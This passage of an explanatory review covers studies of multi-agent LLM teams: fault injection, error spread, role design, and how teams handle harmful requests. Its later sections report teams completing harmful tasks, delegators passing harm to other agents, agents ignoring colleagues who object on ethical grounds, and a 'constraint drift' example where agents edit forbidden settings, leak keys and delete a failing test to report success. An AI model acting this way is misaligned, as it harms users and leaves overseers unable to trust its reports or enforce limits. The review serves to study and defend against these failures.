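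Some injected errors improved the results. An obvious mistake could prompt another agent to ask for a correction, and the rewrite sometimes also fixed an older bug. Three of the systems did better when the corrupted share of lines rose from 40 to 60 percent, because the other agents were more likely to notice the errors. Subtle errors were harder to catch. All six systems could accept a bug if a false comment in the code marked it as fixed.

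Huang and colleagues also tested two repairs that relate more directly to rigid roles. One added a line to each agent's instructions allowing it to challenge the work it received. The other added an inspector that checked and corrected every message. The table gives accuracy for the Self-collaboration team on programming problems.

| | No repair | Agents may challenge | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
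| No faults | 76.2% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Coder with faulty instructions | 43.3% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Coder with corrupted messages | 40.9% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% |

Giving agents permission to challenge recovered 83 to 88 percent of the lost accuracy without changing their roles. It lowered the healthy team's accuracy by less than two points. Much of the linear team's fragility apparently came from agents that could have recognised a mistake but didn't treat objecting as part of their job.

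### Messages that go missing on the way

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) interfered with the messages between agents that were working normally. Some messages never arrived or came too late, while others arrived incomplete, corrupted or out of date. The study covers more than 29,000 runs with three recent open-weight models on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair.

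| Structure | How the worker's evidence travels | Success under faults |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Through a verifier to the agent that decides | 3.3% |
| Hierarchical | To a supervisor, which checks it and decides | 3.2% |
| Flat | Through a verifier to the agent that decides, and also directly to that agent | 53.0% |

The "flat" team has the same planner, worker, verifier and decision agent as the sequential one, with the same fixed jobs, and differs only in having one extra link. The result therefore doesn't show that teams without roles do better. If anything, it suggests that a team with rigid roles can become much more robust without loosening them.

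The extra link helps only when the lost message is the one carrying the worker's evidence. In that case, the flat team succeeded 66.5 percentage points more often than the sequential one. When an earlier message was lost, such as the worker's instructions, the teams' success rates differed by less than one percentage point, because the worker then had nothing to send by either route.

Five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment affected the evidence message, so the 53.0 percent average favours the flat team. The researchers also designed the second copy to bypass the fault. In a follow-up in which the fault affected every route, the flat team failed all 18 runs.

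The scoring also made the other teams look worse. On some tasks, a run succeeded only if the expected evidence had arrived to support the answer, so a correct answer could count as a failure. A sequential team that had lost its only copy of the evidence had little chance of passing. Requiring evidence is reasonable where somebody must be able to audit the result, but a team that scored 3.3 percent may have answered correctly in more than 3.3 percent of its runs.

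Repeating a step can work as well as a second route. In the website administration tasks, agents looked up tables repeatedly, so a later lookup could replace a lost one. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 such runs by sequential and hierarchical teams using one of the models. The team received another table after the loss in 82 runs, and 74 of these succeeded, while all 28 runs without another table failed.

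Changing the model rescued only 0.2 to 4.5 percent of failed runs, while adding the flat team's extra link rescued 19.3 to 27.0 percent. Even a very capable model can't reason about evidence it never received, although it might notice the gap and ask for another copy if its role allows that.

### Silent failures

A missing message often stops a team, but an incomplete one may look normal. Zhou and colleagues found that 1,722 of 8,335 failed runs with complete records (20.7 percent) continued after the fault with no immediate sign of failure.

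| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Evidence arrived with parts missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence arrived corrupted | 26.3% |
| An old message arrived in place of the new one | 10.0% |
| The request never arrived | 2.3% |
| Evidence never arrived or missed its deadline | 0% |

In one run on a Reddit-style website, the evidence message lost three required fields on its way to the verifier, which accepted the incomplete message. The team's answer was correct, but the run failed because the evidence for it was incomplete. A schema that required those fields would have caught the error.

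The overall figure of 20.7 percent depends on the mix of faults the researchers chose, so operators can't use it to predict how many failures will be silent in practice. The differences between faults are more informative.

The second route removed many visible failures but few silent ones. In a matched set of runs, total failures fell from 94.6 percent of sequential runs to 32.1 percent of flat ones, while silent failures fell only from 17.6 to 16.6 percent. As a result, more than half of the flat team's failures were silent, compared with about 19 percent of the sequential team's.

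A successful run can hide a fault. In one follow-up, the flat team completed every task despite the faults, but in 97.2 percent of those runs, an agent had accepted bad evidence. The team still succeeded because a clean copy arrived by another route. An operator who looked only at success rates would have no reason to repair the faulty link, and might discover it only when the other route failed too.

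Lost messages and bad evidence also need different repairs. Zhou and colleagues tested two. One resent missing requests and ignored duplicates, while the other looked for incomplete or inconsistent evidence and fetched it again from the source. Of 106 failures, the first repair fixed 72 and the second fixed the other 34, with no overlap. Resending corrupted evidence did not help because the new copy contained the same error.

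### What the figure of 17.2 measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a separate study from TeamBench, compared single agents with four kinds of team. It examined the mistakes they ordinarily made, without injecting faults. The 260 combinations of model, benchmark and structure had similar computing budgets.

The best-known result is that teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while a central coordinator limited this to 4.4 times. These figures don't show how much more often the teams failed overall. Single agents already failed 53.4 percent of the time on average, so a 17-fold increase in the failure rate would be impossible.

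The table shows the published amplification factors alongside the average success rates. The third column is each structure's failure rate divided by the single agent's.

| Structure | Success rate | Failures relative to one agent | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, with software joining their outputs | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Peers who debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
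| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator, with some messages between peers | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The amplification factor is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text agents produce during a run. Kim and colleagues report a separate ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3 for final errors. The peers who debated had a higher amplification factor than the team with a coordinator, but they succeeded slightly more often.

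The factor is hard to interpret even as a measure of work. Independent agents never exchange messages, and the paper records no coordination failures for them, yet they have the highest factor. The researchers also applied a single value for each structure to all six benchmarks. In their statistical model, the factor did not significantly predict success on its own. It is therefore weak evidence that central control makes teams safer.

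There is better evidence that coordinators catch some mistakes. Agents with a coordinator failed in 8.3 percent of cases to use information they had already established, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 percent for single agents. Independent agents, whose outputs nobody compared, showed no such improvement. But reducing these mistakes didn't raise the average success rate, perhaps because coordination used computing budget that a single agent could spend on the task.

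Scores varied far more by type of task than they did, on average, between coordinated teams. On financial research, a team with a coordinator scored 63.1 percent, compared with 34.9 percent for a single agent, a relative gain of 80.8 percent. On PlanCraft, a set of crafting puzzles based on Minecraft, independent agents scored 17.0 percent, compared with 56.8 percent for a single agent, a relative loss of 70.0 percent.

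Those two extremes differ in structure as well as task. But the team with a coordinator also lost 50.3 percent on PlanCraft, so structure can't explain most of the contrast. Financial research divides into parts, such as company filings and news, that agents can study at the same time, while each step in PlanCraft depends on the last. The PlanCraft coordinator assigned one agent to find a recipe and another to check the inventory, although a single agent could look up the recipe in one step and already see the inventory.

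### Why the rankings disagree

Hierarchical teams did best in Huang and colleagues' study but came last in Zhou and colleagues'. In Kim and colleagues' study, teams with a coordinator did about as well as a single agent. These results are compatible because the studies introduced different faults and used "hierarchical" for different structures.

| Study | What went wrong | Team under an upper agent | Where else sound information could come from |
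|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | One agent's work | Several agents contributing to the same answer | Another agent working on the same problem |
| Zhou and colleagues | A message in transit | One worker | Nowhere, except in the flat team or through a repeated lookup |
| Kim and colleagues | Ordinary mistakes by any agent | Several workers with a coordinator | Other workers, if their parts of the task overlap |

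A supervisor with one worker has only one source of evidence and one route for receiving it. It lacks the advantage of a judge who hears two debaters, even if both structures are called hierarchical. In both fault-injection studies, the teams that withstood the faults had another source of sound information when the first failed.

A second route and a second source protect against different faults, though. Suppose a worker can send evidence to the agent that decides either through a verifier or directly, and each handoff works 90 percent of the time. Using invented numbers and assuming that handoffs fail independently, the chance that the evidence arrives is

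through the verifier only: 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent

by either route: 1 − (0.1 × 0.19) ≈ 98 percent

Now suppose every message arrives, but the worker's evidence is wrong, and each agent that reads it accepts it half the time. The chance that the deciding agent accepts the false evidence is

through the verifier only: 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent

by either route: 1 − (0.5 × 0.75) = 62.5 percent

The link that almost eliminates lost evidence also lets false evidence bypass the verifier. Zhou and colleagues' flat team didn't have this problem with corrupted evidence, because the corruption affected one copy in transit and left the other intact. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the faulty agent was the source of the errors, so a second link from that agent would have delivered more of them. Having a second agent do the same work did help.

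The designer can limit this trade-off by choosing what the extra link carries. In the invoicing team, the release software could receive the test result directly from the test program as well as through the verifier. It would then have the result even if the verifier's message got lost, and the executor couldn't use the link to falsely claim that the test had passed. The link would run only one way, so it wouldn't create a loop in which agents repeat a mistake to one another.

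### When every agent starts from the same mistake

Extra agents and routes may help little if they all start with the same false information. If the customer's complaint gives the wrong invoice number, the planner, executor and verifier could all examine the wrong invoice and agree about it.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared errors in shared input with errors given to one agent. They tested six structures, including a chain, a hierarchy, a debate and a mesh, with three Qwen models on questions that require facts from several documents. Averaged over the six structures, an error in the shared input reduced accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. An error given to one agent reduced it by about 2 to 4 points.

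Structure still affected how much accuracy a team lost. With the 14-billion-parameter model, a shared error cut the mesh's accuracy from 38 to 8 percent, but a team that worked in rounds of feedback fell only from 34 to 28 percent. The largest model was the most accurate in every structure before the errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 percentage points.

The mesh result fits the idea that dense links help errors spread, but it doesn't test the *βλ* condition directly. All the agents that read the shared input received the error at the start, so the error could do damage without spreading between agents.

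*MAS-FIRE*, a 2026 study by Jia, Deng and colleagues, is another test that injects faults. According to Zhou and colleagues, it includes communication faults in a broader list of ways LLM teams go wrong. Yu and colleagues list it among the studies that examine both team structure and recovery. Their own method uses measurements of individual agents to try to predict how far an error will spread.

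The method first runs the same question with and without an injected error. It measures how much the error changes what each agent reads, and how much that in turn changes what the agent writes. It then multiplies these effects along each path through the team and adds up the paths. A simplified version for one kind of error is

effect on the answer = sum over all paths of (effect of step 1 × effect of step 2 × …)

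If each of three steps in a chain passes on 90 percent of an error, about 73 percent of the error reaches the answer. This calculation measures how much of an error survives one pass through the chain, which the largest eigenvalue does not. It can also cover feedback loops with a fixed number of rounds by treating each round as a new set of steps.

On the main set of questions, the new method's predicted ranking of how strongly errors would affect different setups had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that related the initial error directly to the final answer. But the new method was only slightly better at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. It is therefore more useful for choosing which part of a team to repair than for estimating how often the team will fail.

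Yu and colleagues also built ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark of 1,500 questions from ten sources and subject areas, ranging from the Roman Empire to gene editing. The correlation between predicted and measured rankings varied from 0.50 to 0.93 across these areas, so a designer would need to check the method on the kind of task the team will do before relying on it.

The predictions helped the researchers choose where to intervene. In teams running on the 14-billion-parameter model, disabling an agent's function reduced accuracy to about 17 percent, compared with 32 percent for healthy teams. Restoring the original prompt of the agent the method selected raised accuracy to about 31 percent. Restoring the agent whose output had changed most worked less well, because that agent may only have been reacting to a fault in an earlier agent.

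A separate test without injected errors used the method to choose one agent to receive relevant reference text. Compared with giving the team no text, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and token use by 16 percent. Giving the text to every agent used many more tokens. Compared with giving it to one agent, accuracy was only slightly higher with one model and lower with another, but more clearly higher with the 14-billion-parameter model.

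## Divided responsibility and harmful requests

Besides making honest mistakes, a team may receive a request that it should refuse. For example, someone might ask the invoicing team to bill customers for work the firm never did. With rigid roles, the planner reads the request, but the executor gets only an instruction to add a charge to an invoice.

One view is that this separation protects the customers from fraud, because no agent has the tools to carry out the whole scheme and the request must get past several agents, any of which might refuse. The opposite view is that separation exposes them to it, because adding a charge is ordinary work and an executor that sees only that step has no reason to object.

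Which effect is larger depends on how much less often agents refuse when they see only part of a task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent working alone refuses 75 percent of harmful requests, so 25 percent get through. If three agents each read the whole request and refuse independently at that rate, about 1.6 percent get through (0.25³). If each sees only its own step and refuses 20 percent of the time, about 51 percent get through (0.8³). The team is safer than the single agent only if each member refuses more than about 37 percent of the time, and that threshold is higher if the agents tend to miss the same requests.

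### How often teams completed harmful tasks

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested one agent and 12 team designs on harmful tasks from three existing benchmarks. In these benchmarks, agents control a web browser (100 tasks), write code (160) or operate a desktop computer (44). The browser tests covered six models, and the others covered two or three. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o, the main model, completed in some of these designs. Each specialist has only some of the tools.

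| Design | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Planner and one executor | 5% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Star, two specialists | 38% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Star, three specialists | 27% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
| Star, four specialists | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain, four specialists | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

In the browser tests, a single executor may have helped slightly, though the drop from 10 tasks to 5 could easily be chance. Two specialists nearly quadrupled the rate, which chance can't plausibly explain. In the coding tests, every team did worse than the single agent, but the rate fell as the number of specialists rose from two to four. That drop was 13 tasks out of 160, so some of it may be chance. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the coding specialists' overlapping tools provided some redundancy.

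With four specialists, the star was the riskiest structure in the browser tests but the safest in the coding tests. The chain, which can also be fragile when agents make honest mistakes, was by far the riskiest in the coding tests. The desktop results are much less certain because the difference between one agent and the chain is based on 2 tasks against 7.

Performance on ordinary tasks didn't predict how often a system would complete harmful ones. A star of four specialists and a mesh with shared memory both completed 97.6 percent of ordinary browser tasks, but the star completed 31 percent of the harmful tasks and the mesh 8 percent.

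### Why the teams refused less

Hagag and colleagues also recorded when GPT-4o refused. The remaining runs in each row took some harmful action without finishing the task.

| Test and design | Refused while planning | Refused later | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, one agent | 75% | 1% | 10% |
| Browser, planner and one executor | 94% | 0% | 5% |
| Browser, two specialists | 40% | 2% | 38% |
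| Coding, one agent | 84.4% | 2.5% | 9.4% |
| Coding, two specialists | 14.4% | 35.6% | 25.6% |

The extra checkpoints helped in the coding tests, where the two-specialist team refused about 42 percent of the tasks that got past planning. But refusals during planning fell so much that the overall refusal rate still dropped from 87 to 50 percent. In the browser tests, the team refused only 2 of the 60 tasks that got past planning, perhaps because it is harder to tell the purpose of a single browser action than of a piece of code.

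Hagag and colleagues tentatively attribute the pattern to a gap in responsibility. No agent assesses the whole task, because the specialists receive isolated instructions and the planner divides the work without judging it. Isolated instructions could explain the browser specialists' behaviour but not the planner's, because the planner had the whole request in both designs. It refused 94 of 100 requests when it had one executor and only 40 when it had two specialists. Its instructions may have focused it on dividing the work, or it may have left the judgement to other agents. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

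Another test gave every agent the team's full history without changing anyone's tools. Across six comparisons, harmful completions fell in only one (the coding mesh, from 20.6 to 15 percent), stayed the same in one and rose by 1 to 6 points in the other four. This is evidence against the narrow view being the main problem. But a history of completed steps is not a clear statement of the purpose, and it may even make the work look approved. The browser mesh is better evidence that a wide view helps, because its agents could all see the goal and it had the lowest rate of harmful completions of any four-specialist structure in the browser tests.

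### How much depends on the model

GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, completed at most 3 percent of harmful browser tasks in any design. It completed none of the harmful coding tasks in 11 of the 13 designs and at most 2 of 160 in the other two. It completed 11.4 percent of the harmful desktop tasks alone and up to 15.9 percent in a team, a difference of two tasks. The design mattered far more with weaker models. Using two browser specialists raised the completion rate from 9 to 40 percent with Qwen3-VL and from 27 to 42 percent with Llama 70B.

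*Structural Safety Generalisation in Agentic AI Setups*, also from ICML 2026, tests whether five other models still refuse a harmful request when it crosses file and agent boundaries. Across 11 conditions, Qwen3.6-Plus stayed robust, while DeepSeek V3.2 was vulnerable in a multi-agent setup. Gemma 4 was more vulnerable alone than in a team, where its scores were close to zero. A boundary between agents can therefore weaken refusal in one model and apparently strengthen it in another.

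*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with tests of six fairly recent models. It tested each model on 49 harmful tasks, first alone and then as a pair of agents running on that model, one of which could delegate to the other.

| Model | Full compliance alone | Delegator passed on the harm | Second agent fully carried out its instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
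| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 6% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 24% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 2% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 2% | 37% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14% | 31% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 65% | 78% |

The last column may overstate the harm, because it counts every instruction the second agent carried out, even if the delegator had made it harmless. Ying and colleagues argue that the delegators often removed only part of the harm. In a version with tools, GPT-5's second agent made malicious tool calls on 35 percent of tasks. This supports their argument, but there was no single agent with tools for comparison.

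The delegators, unlike the single agents, were also under pressure to finish. Removing that pressure cut DeepSeek's rate from 78 to 47 percent, still well above its 31 percent when working alone. Warning the delegator that it would be held responsible for the second agent's actions cut the rate to 22 percent. This suggests DeepSeek had been treating delegated harm as another agent's responsibility. The same warning raised GPT-5's rate from 37 to 53 percent, but GPT-5 also removed the harm from more instructions, so some of this increase may come from harmless work.

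Testing each agent separately can't settle whether a team is safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) includes a proof that two agents can each be safe on every input and still form an unsafe pair.

### Refusals and objections that don't count

Some teams refuse harmful requests more often than a single agent does. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) compared existing agent frameworks using GPT-4o. A single agent refused 20 percent of a set of harmful web tasks, while four teams refused between 30 and 58 percent. But four of the five teams refused harmful coding tasks less often than the single agent did.

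A refusal also has to stop the work. When the planner in Magentic-One refused, the software had no instruction to halt and called the next agent anyway. On a benchmark of explicitly harmful requests, the planner stopped only 3.5 percent of tasks, and later agents stopped another 52 percent. In a team built with the LangGraph framework, the planner alone stopped 79 percent. The later agents were a useful safeguard, but Magentic-One needed them partly because its planner had no effective way to stop a task.

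Agents can also ignore or exclude a colleague that objects. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues gave teams and single agents 12 business tasks in which profit conflicted with ethics. The teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics. In the consulting tasks, some agents ignored e-mails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, or left those colleagues out of later conversations. In the software tasks, agents solved separate parts of the problem, and none kept track of the ethical goal. The gap between teams and single agents was much smaller in the consulting tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, while changing the organisation's structure made little difference.

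### How a limit loses its force

A team of agents can also do harm that the user has explicitly forbidden. In May 2026, Li, Ma and colleagues named this problem "constraint drift" in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. A limit stated at the start weakens as agents summarise it, delegate work and call tools. It holds only if the agent still has it when acting, the agent's permissions reflect it and software can check the action against it. A person must also be able to work out afterwards why the system allowed the action.

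Their main example is a team that fixes a login bug. The user forbids it to delete tests, change production settings or expose secret keys. The drift could happen like this:

1. A summary turns "do not delete outside auth" (the login code) into "clean up irrelevant files".
2. An agent with permission to inspect the production settings delegates the job, and the next agent treats this as permission to edit them.
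3. Another agent copies a secret key into an internal message.
4. The cleanup agent deletes a failing test, so the remaining tests pass and the team reports success.

The final patch may look fine, and the log may show the deletion without showing what authorised it. Checking only the final answer would miss most of this. In 4,979 recorded runs from another benchmark, Li, Ma and colleagues found private information in 27 percent of final answers and in the messages between agents in 69 percent of runs. Filtering the final answers cut the rate of leaks there to 3 percent but left the rate in messages between agents unchanged.

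Summaries seem especially likely to lose prohibitions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) examined 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions. When an agent's memory filled up and a model summarised it, the summary dropped 6 percent of the instructions about what to build but 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a lost requirement from the files it has written, but those files may not show that it was told to leave something else alone.

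These sessions did not test role separation, and a lost rule doesn't always cause a violation. In Salle and colleagues' benchmark runs, cheating began before the first summary, so the summaries can't have started it.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested handoffs between roles. A reviewer correctly found that a task lacked a required approval, but the message to the executor often reduced this requirement to a caveat. Given a set of these weakened messages, the executor chose a forbidden action 85.2 percent of the time. Restoring the full requirement, including who could approve the action and what to do in the meantime, cut this rate to zero.

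In a related test, adding only a clear "stop" label also eliminated forbidden actions, while adding only the missing requirement left them at 73 percent. A typed message with a required stop field could therefore help a lot, if the sender fills it in correctly. The 85.2 percent figure doesn't measure how often real teams fail, because Sun and colleagues deliberately created conditions that weaken limits and told the executor to treat caveats as non-blocking.

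### Carrying the limit along

Li, Ma and colleagues propose storing important limits outside the conversation. Each limit becomes a signed record with a link to the original rule, a test that software can apply, the actions it covers, its priority, an expiry time and a version number. Before a critical action, software checks that the agent has the current version, that its permissions cover the action, that any information being sent is allowed to go to its destination and that the rule's test passes. It also requires evidence for the action and logs the decision.

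In the login example, the repair agent could edit only the login code, and the cleanup agent could remove only temporary files. The software would stop both agents from deleting a test, even if a summary had turned the original rule into "clean up irrelevant files".

Permissions also need to narrow as agents delegate. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a rule for this:

*S*(*p*ᵢ) = *S*(*p*ᵢ₋₁) ⊓ *S*_role(*p*ᵢ)

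*S*(*p*ᵢ) is the set of actions the agent receiving the work may take. It includes only actions that the delegator may take and the receiving agent's role also allows. Software calculates this overlap, so an agent can't grant extra authority through its instructions. In the invoicing team, if the planner may only read files, it can't pass on permission to edit them, so the executor would have to get that permission directly from the user or from a coordinator that holds it.

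Some limits are hard to turn into software tests. "Be careful with this data" is too vague, and a rule to keep records may conflict with a rule to delete private information. Checks can also slow the team down or miss side effects. Li, Ma and colleagues would apply strict checks only to critical actions, such as deleting files or sending data outside, and leave unclear cases to people.

Overly strict checks can also make a system useless. When the researchers replayed recorded runs, their strictest policy removed all the forbidden information from the messages but also every permitted detail from the final answers. A more selective policy kept all the permitted details but let forbidden information through in 1.7 percent of runs. A replay can't show how agents would have responded without the removed text, so live teams might do worse.

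Just copying the user's limits into each summary may achieve much of the benefit. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports no loss of control when summaries kept these limits, compared with 87 percent when they omitted them. Extracting the limits and storing them separately also helps. In one set of tests in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), this preserved most of the limits, while summaries preserved only 17 percent on average. Critical actions still need enforced permissions.

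### Narrow permissions and a narrow view

Narrow permissions are the most useful part of a rigid role for preventing harm. When software enforces them, as TeamBench's containers do, they work even if an agent doesn't recognise the harm. But specialists with narrow permissions can still complete a harmful task if together they have all the tools it needs, as they did in the browser tests.

Permissions therefore protect against harmful requests mainly when the team as a whole lacks a dangerous ability, or when using it requires approval from someone who can judge the purpose. In the invoicing team, software could reject any charge without a matching record of completed work. Even together, the agents could not then bill for invented work unless one of them could create the record.

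Restricting what an agent sees can do harm by removing the information it needs to refuse. But the mixed results from shared memory suggest that showing every agent everything is a poor remedy, and doing so would also spread private data more widely. An agent that takes a consequential action should see the user's original request, the limits that apply, and whatever else its own step requires. For example, the invoicing verifier could read the request to bill for invented work without seeing every customer's payment details. If it refused, the software would have to withhold the release command from every other agent.

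## Letting agents choose their own roles

The invoicing team's three roles suit bug repair. If the firm then wants its invoices in five languages, the planner will have little to diagnose and the one executor will have too much to write. If the executor's model goes offline halfway through, no other agent will have permission to edit the code. A team can therefore adapt by revising its division of labour for a new task, or by reorganising when an agent fails or conditions change. Recovering from a wrong answer is a separate ability, and the role-free maths team seems to have been better at it largely because it submitted more often.

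*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, uses the term "dynamic role allocation" for the alternative to fixed roles, where agents select or adjust their roles as they work. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) concludes that fixed roles copy a human limitation that agents don't have, because a language model only needs a different prompt to change roles, while an analyst needs retraining to become an architect.

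### Four ways to settle who does what

Dochkina tested this idea in more than 20,000 task runs, with eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. The main comparison covers four protocols, from central control to full autonomy.

| Protocol | How the team works | What an agent can use to choose its role | Model calls for *N* agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent reads the task and gives every other agent a role, then they work in parallel | Nothing, since the coordinator chooses | *N* + 1 |
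| Sequential | Agents work one at a time in a fixed order, and each picks a role or sits out | The finished work of every earlier agent | *N* |
| Broadcast | All agents announce the role they intend to take, then all make a final choice | The other agents' intentions | 2*N* |
| Shared | All agents choose and work at the same time | A record of roles from earlier tasks | *N* |

Under the Sequential protocol, the first invoicing agent might decide to trace the source of the wrong date. The second would read the trace and might write the repair. The third might notice that the payment reminders use the same code and check those, and a fourth might find nothing left to do and sit out. Under the Shared protocol, all four might trace the source of the date, because none could see that another had started.

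The synthetic tasks ranged from a security review in a single field to disputes in which a company's chief executive, lawyers and finance chief wanted different things. A separate language model graded each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The quality score is the total divided by 16, so it runs from 0.25 to 1.

| Protocol | Pilot: 8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini | Later test: 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
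|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | 0.510 | Not reported |
| Shared | 0.503 | Not reported |

In the later test, Sequential teams averaged 14.0 out of 16 points from the judge, and Coordinator teams averaged 12.3. The open-weight models DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5 showed similar gains of about 12 percent. In the pilot, Sequential scored 44 percent higher than Shared, whose agents duplicated one another's roles. Shared, which gave agents full autonomy, therefore did worst, and Sequential, which did best, had a fixed speaking order as its one strict rule.

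The study's largest teams provide less evidence than their size suggests. The 256-agent runs used GPT-4.1-mini on the simplest tasks. They scored 0.967, compared with 0.964 for 64 agents, and cost 4.6 times as much. About 45 percent of the agents in the largest teams did nothing. In a separate series with fixed roles, quality also held steady as teams grew from 8 to 64 agents, so large teams don't need self-chosen roles to maintain quality.

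### Why beating a coordinator doesn't settle the question

The coordinator also reassigned roles for every task, so neither team in the main comparison had permanent roles. The two protocols differ in who chooses the roles and in what agents can read. Sequential agents saw all the earlier work, while the coordinator's workers ran in parallel and couldn't see one another's results. Dochkina attributes Sequential's success mainly to agents seeing the earlier work. If that is right, a team with preset roles might do just as well if its agents worked in the same order and saw the same information, but the protocol comparison didn't include such a team.

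A smaller experiment with eight agents compared free and fixed roles directly.

| Model | Free roles | Fixed roles | Relative difference | Difference in judge's points (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.594 | 0.574 | +3.5% | +0.3 |
| GLM-5 | 0.519 | 0.574 | −9.6% | −0.9 |

The evidence for dropping roles is much weaker here than in the headline. Claude's gain is a third of a point on a 16-point scale, and the paper reports no significance test for either difference. Dochkina also acknowledges that language-model judges may give wordy answers higher scores. That could favour some protocols over others, and no human graders checked the scores.

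Another missing comparison is with a single agent. In a position paper, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose measuring what a team adds by the ratio

Γ = team's performance / best performance of one agent with the same budget

Suppose one agent with the whole team's budget would have scored 0.85, an invented figure. Γ would then be 0.875 / 0.85 ≈ 1.03 for the Sequential team and 0.767 / 0.85 ≈ 0.90 for the Coordinator team. The coordinator would have made the team worse than one agent, and letting agents choose their roles would have done little more than bring the team back to the single agent's level. If the single agent would have scored 0.60 instead, both teams would be well worth using.

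### What happened when agents disappeared

Dochkina tested the second kind of adaptability on teams of 32 agents that could all message one another. Separate tests involved removing a random agent, removing the most connected agent, and replacing the model behind a quarter of the agents. Quality recovered within one round each time.

These tests used three more structured designs instead of the Sequential protocol. The design that assigned subtasks according to agents' developing skills scored 0.959 on a resilience index, compared with 0.844 for the one with fixed roles. This mildly supports flexible roles, although the designs also differed in other ways. In the pilot, Sequential scored 0.829 for resilience and Coordinator 0.774, but the paper doesn't explain how those figures were calculated.

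Losing one of 32 agents is also an easy test. In the fixed-role series, 8 agents did as well as 64, so most teams had plenty of spare agents. A harder test would remove the only agent able to do a necessary job, such as the invoicing team's executor. The paper also lists sudden changes in regulations and priorities in its study design but reports no separate results for them, so how well self-organising teams cope with such changes is still mostly unknown.

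### Whether structure helps weak models and hinders strong ones

Dochkina infers from the results for Claude and GLM-5 that agents do better choosing their own roles above a certain capability threshold and need fixed roles below it. A model supposedly crosses the threshold if it can judge its own competence, reason through many steps and follow instructions precisely.

Two models are too few to locate a threshold, and other results from the same study don't fit one well. GLM-5, the model that did worse with free roles, still gained 12.2 percent from the Sequential protocol, in which agents also choose their own roles. Claude gained 14.1 percent, and GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, gained 13 percent in the pilot. Perhaps even a fairly weak model can choose a sensible role once it has read what the other agents have finished.

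Dochkina also notes that Claude scored 0.689 in a structured design and 0.875 under Sequential, and takes this as a sign that strong models benefit from freedom. But DeepSeek's score fell from 0.978 to 0.829. The two experiments had different tasks and team sizes, so neither change is good evidence about roles.

Independent tests from 2026 give some support to the first half of the claim, that structure helps weak models. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) gave six models the same design for a task-management program in five formats, ranging from ordinary prose to typed code interfaces. A language model scored the finished programs out of 10. The best and worst formats differed by 0.17 points on average for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.92 for GPT-5, but by 0.83 to 2.42 for the four weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash built a third of the required web functions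 from prose and all of them from typed interfaces.

There are exceptions. GPT-5's gap was slightly larger than that of the smaller GPT-5-mini. The widest gap, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from one *structured* format scoring unusually low. Each average covers only three runs, and Sonnet's scores for a single format ranged from 7.25 to 9.50, so chance could explain a gap of less than a point.

Two other studies of single agents also suggest that structure helps weaker models more than strong ones. In *LMBuild* (2026), where agents design structures from parts, Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 61.7 when it could only retrieve ready-made parts and 34.1 when it had to create them all, while the strongest models did as well or better without the ready-made parts. *Select-then-Solve* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3-30B's score on short programming exercises from 18 to 64 percent but lowered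 GPT-5's by 15 points. However, a strong model still benefits from structure that gives it something it can't supply itself. On questions that require outside information, a routine that alternates reasoning with tool use raised GPT-5 from 28 to 72 percent and Qwen3-30B only from 12 to 28.

None of these studies assigned roles to a team. A specification tells an agent what to build, whereas a role also limits what the agent may do, so the results might not apply to roles.

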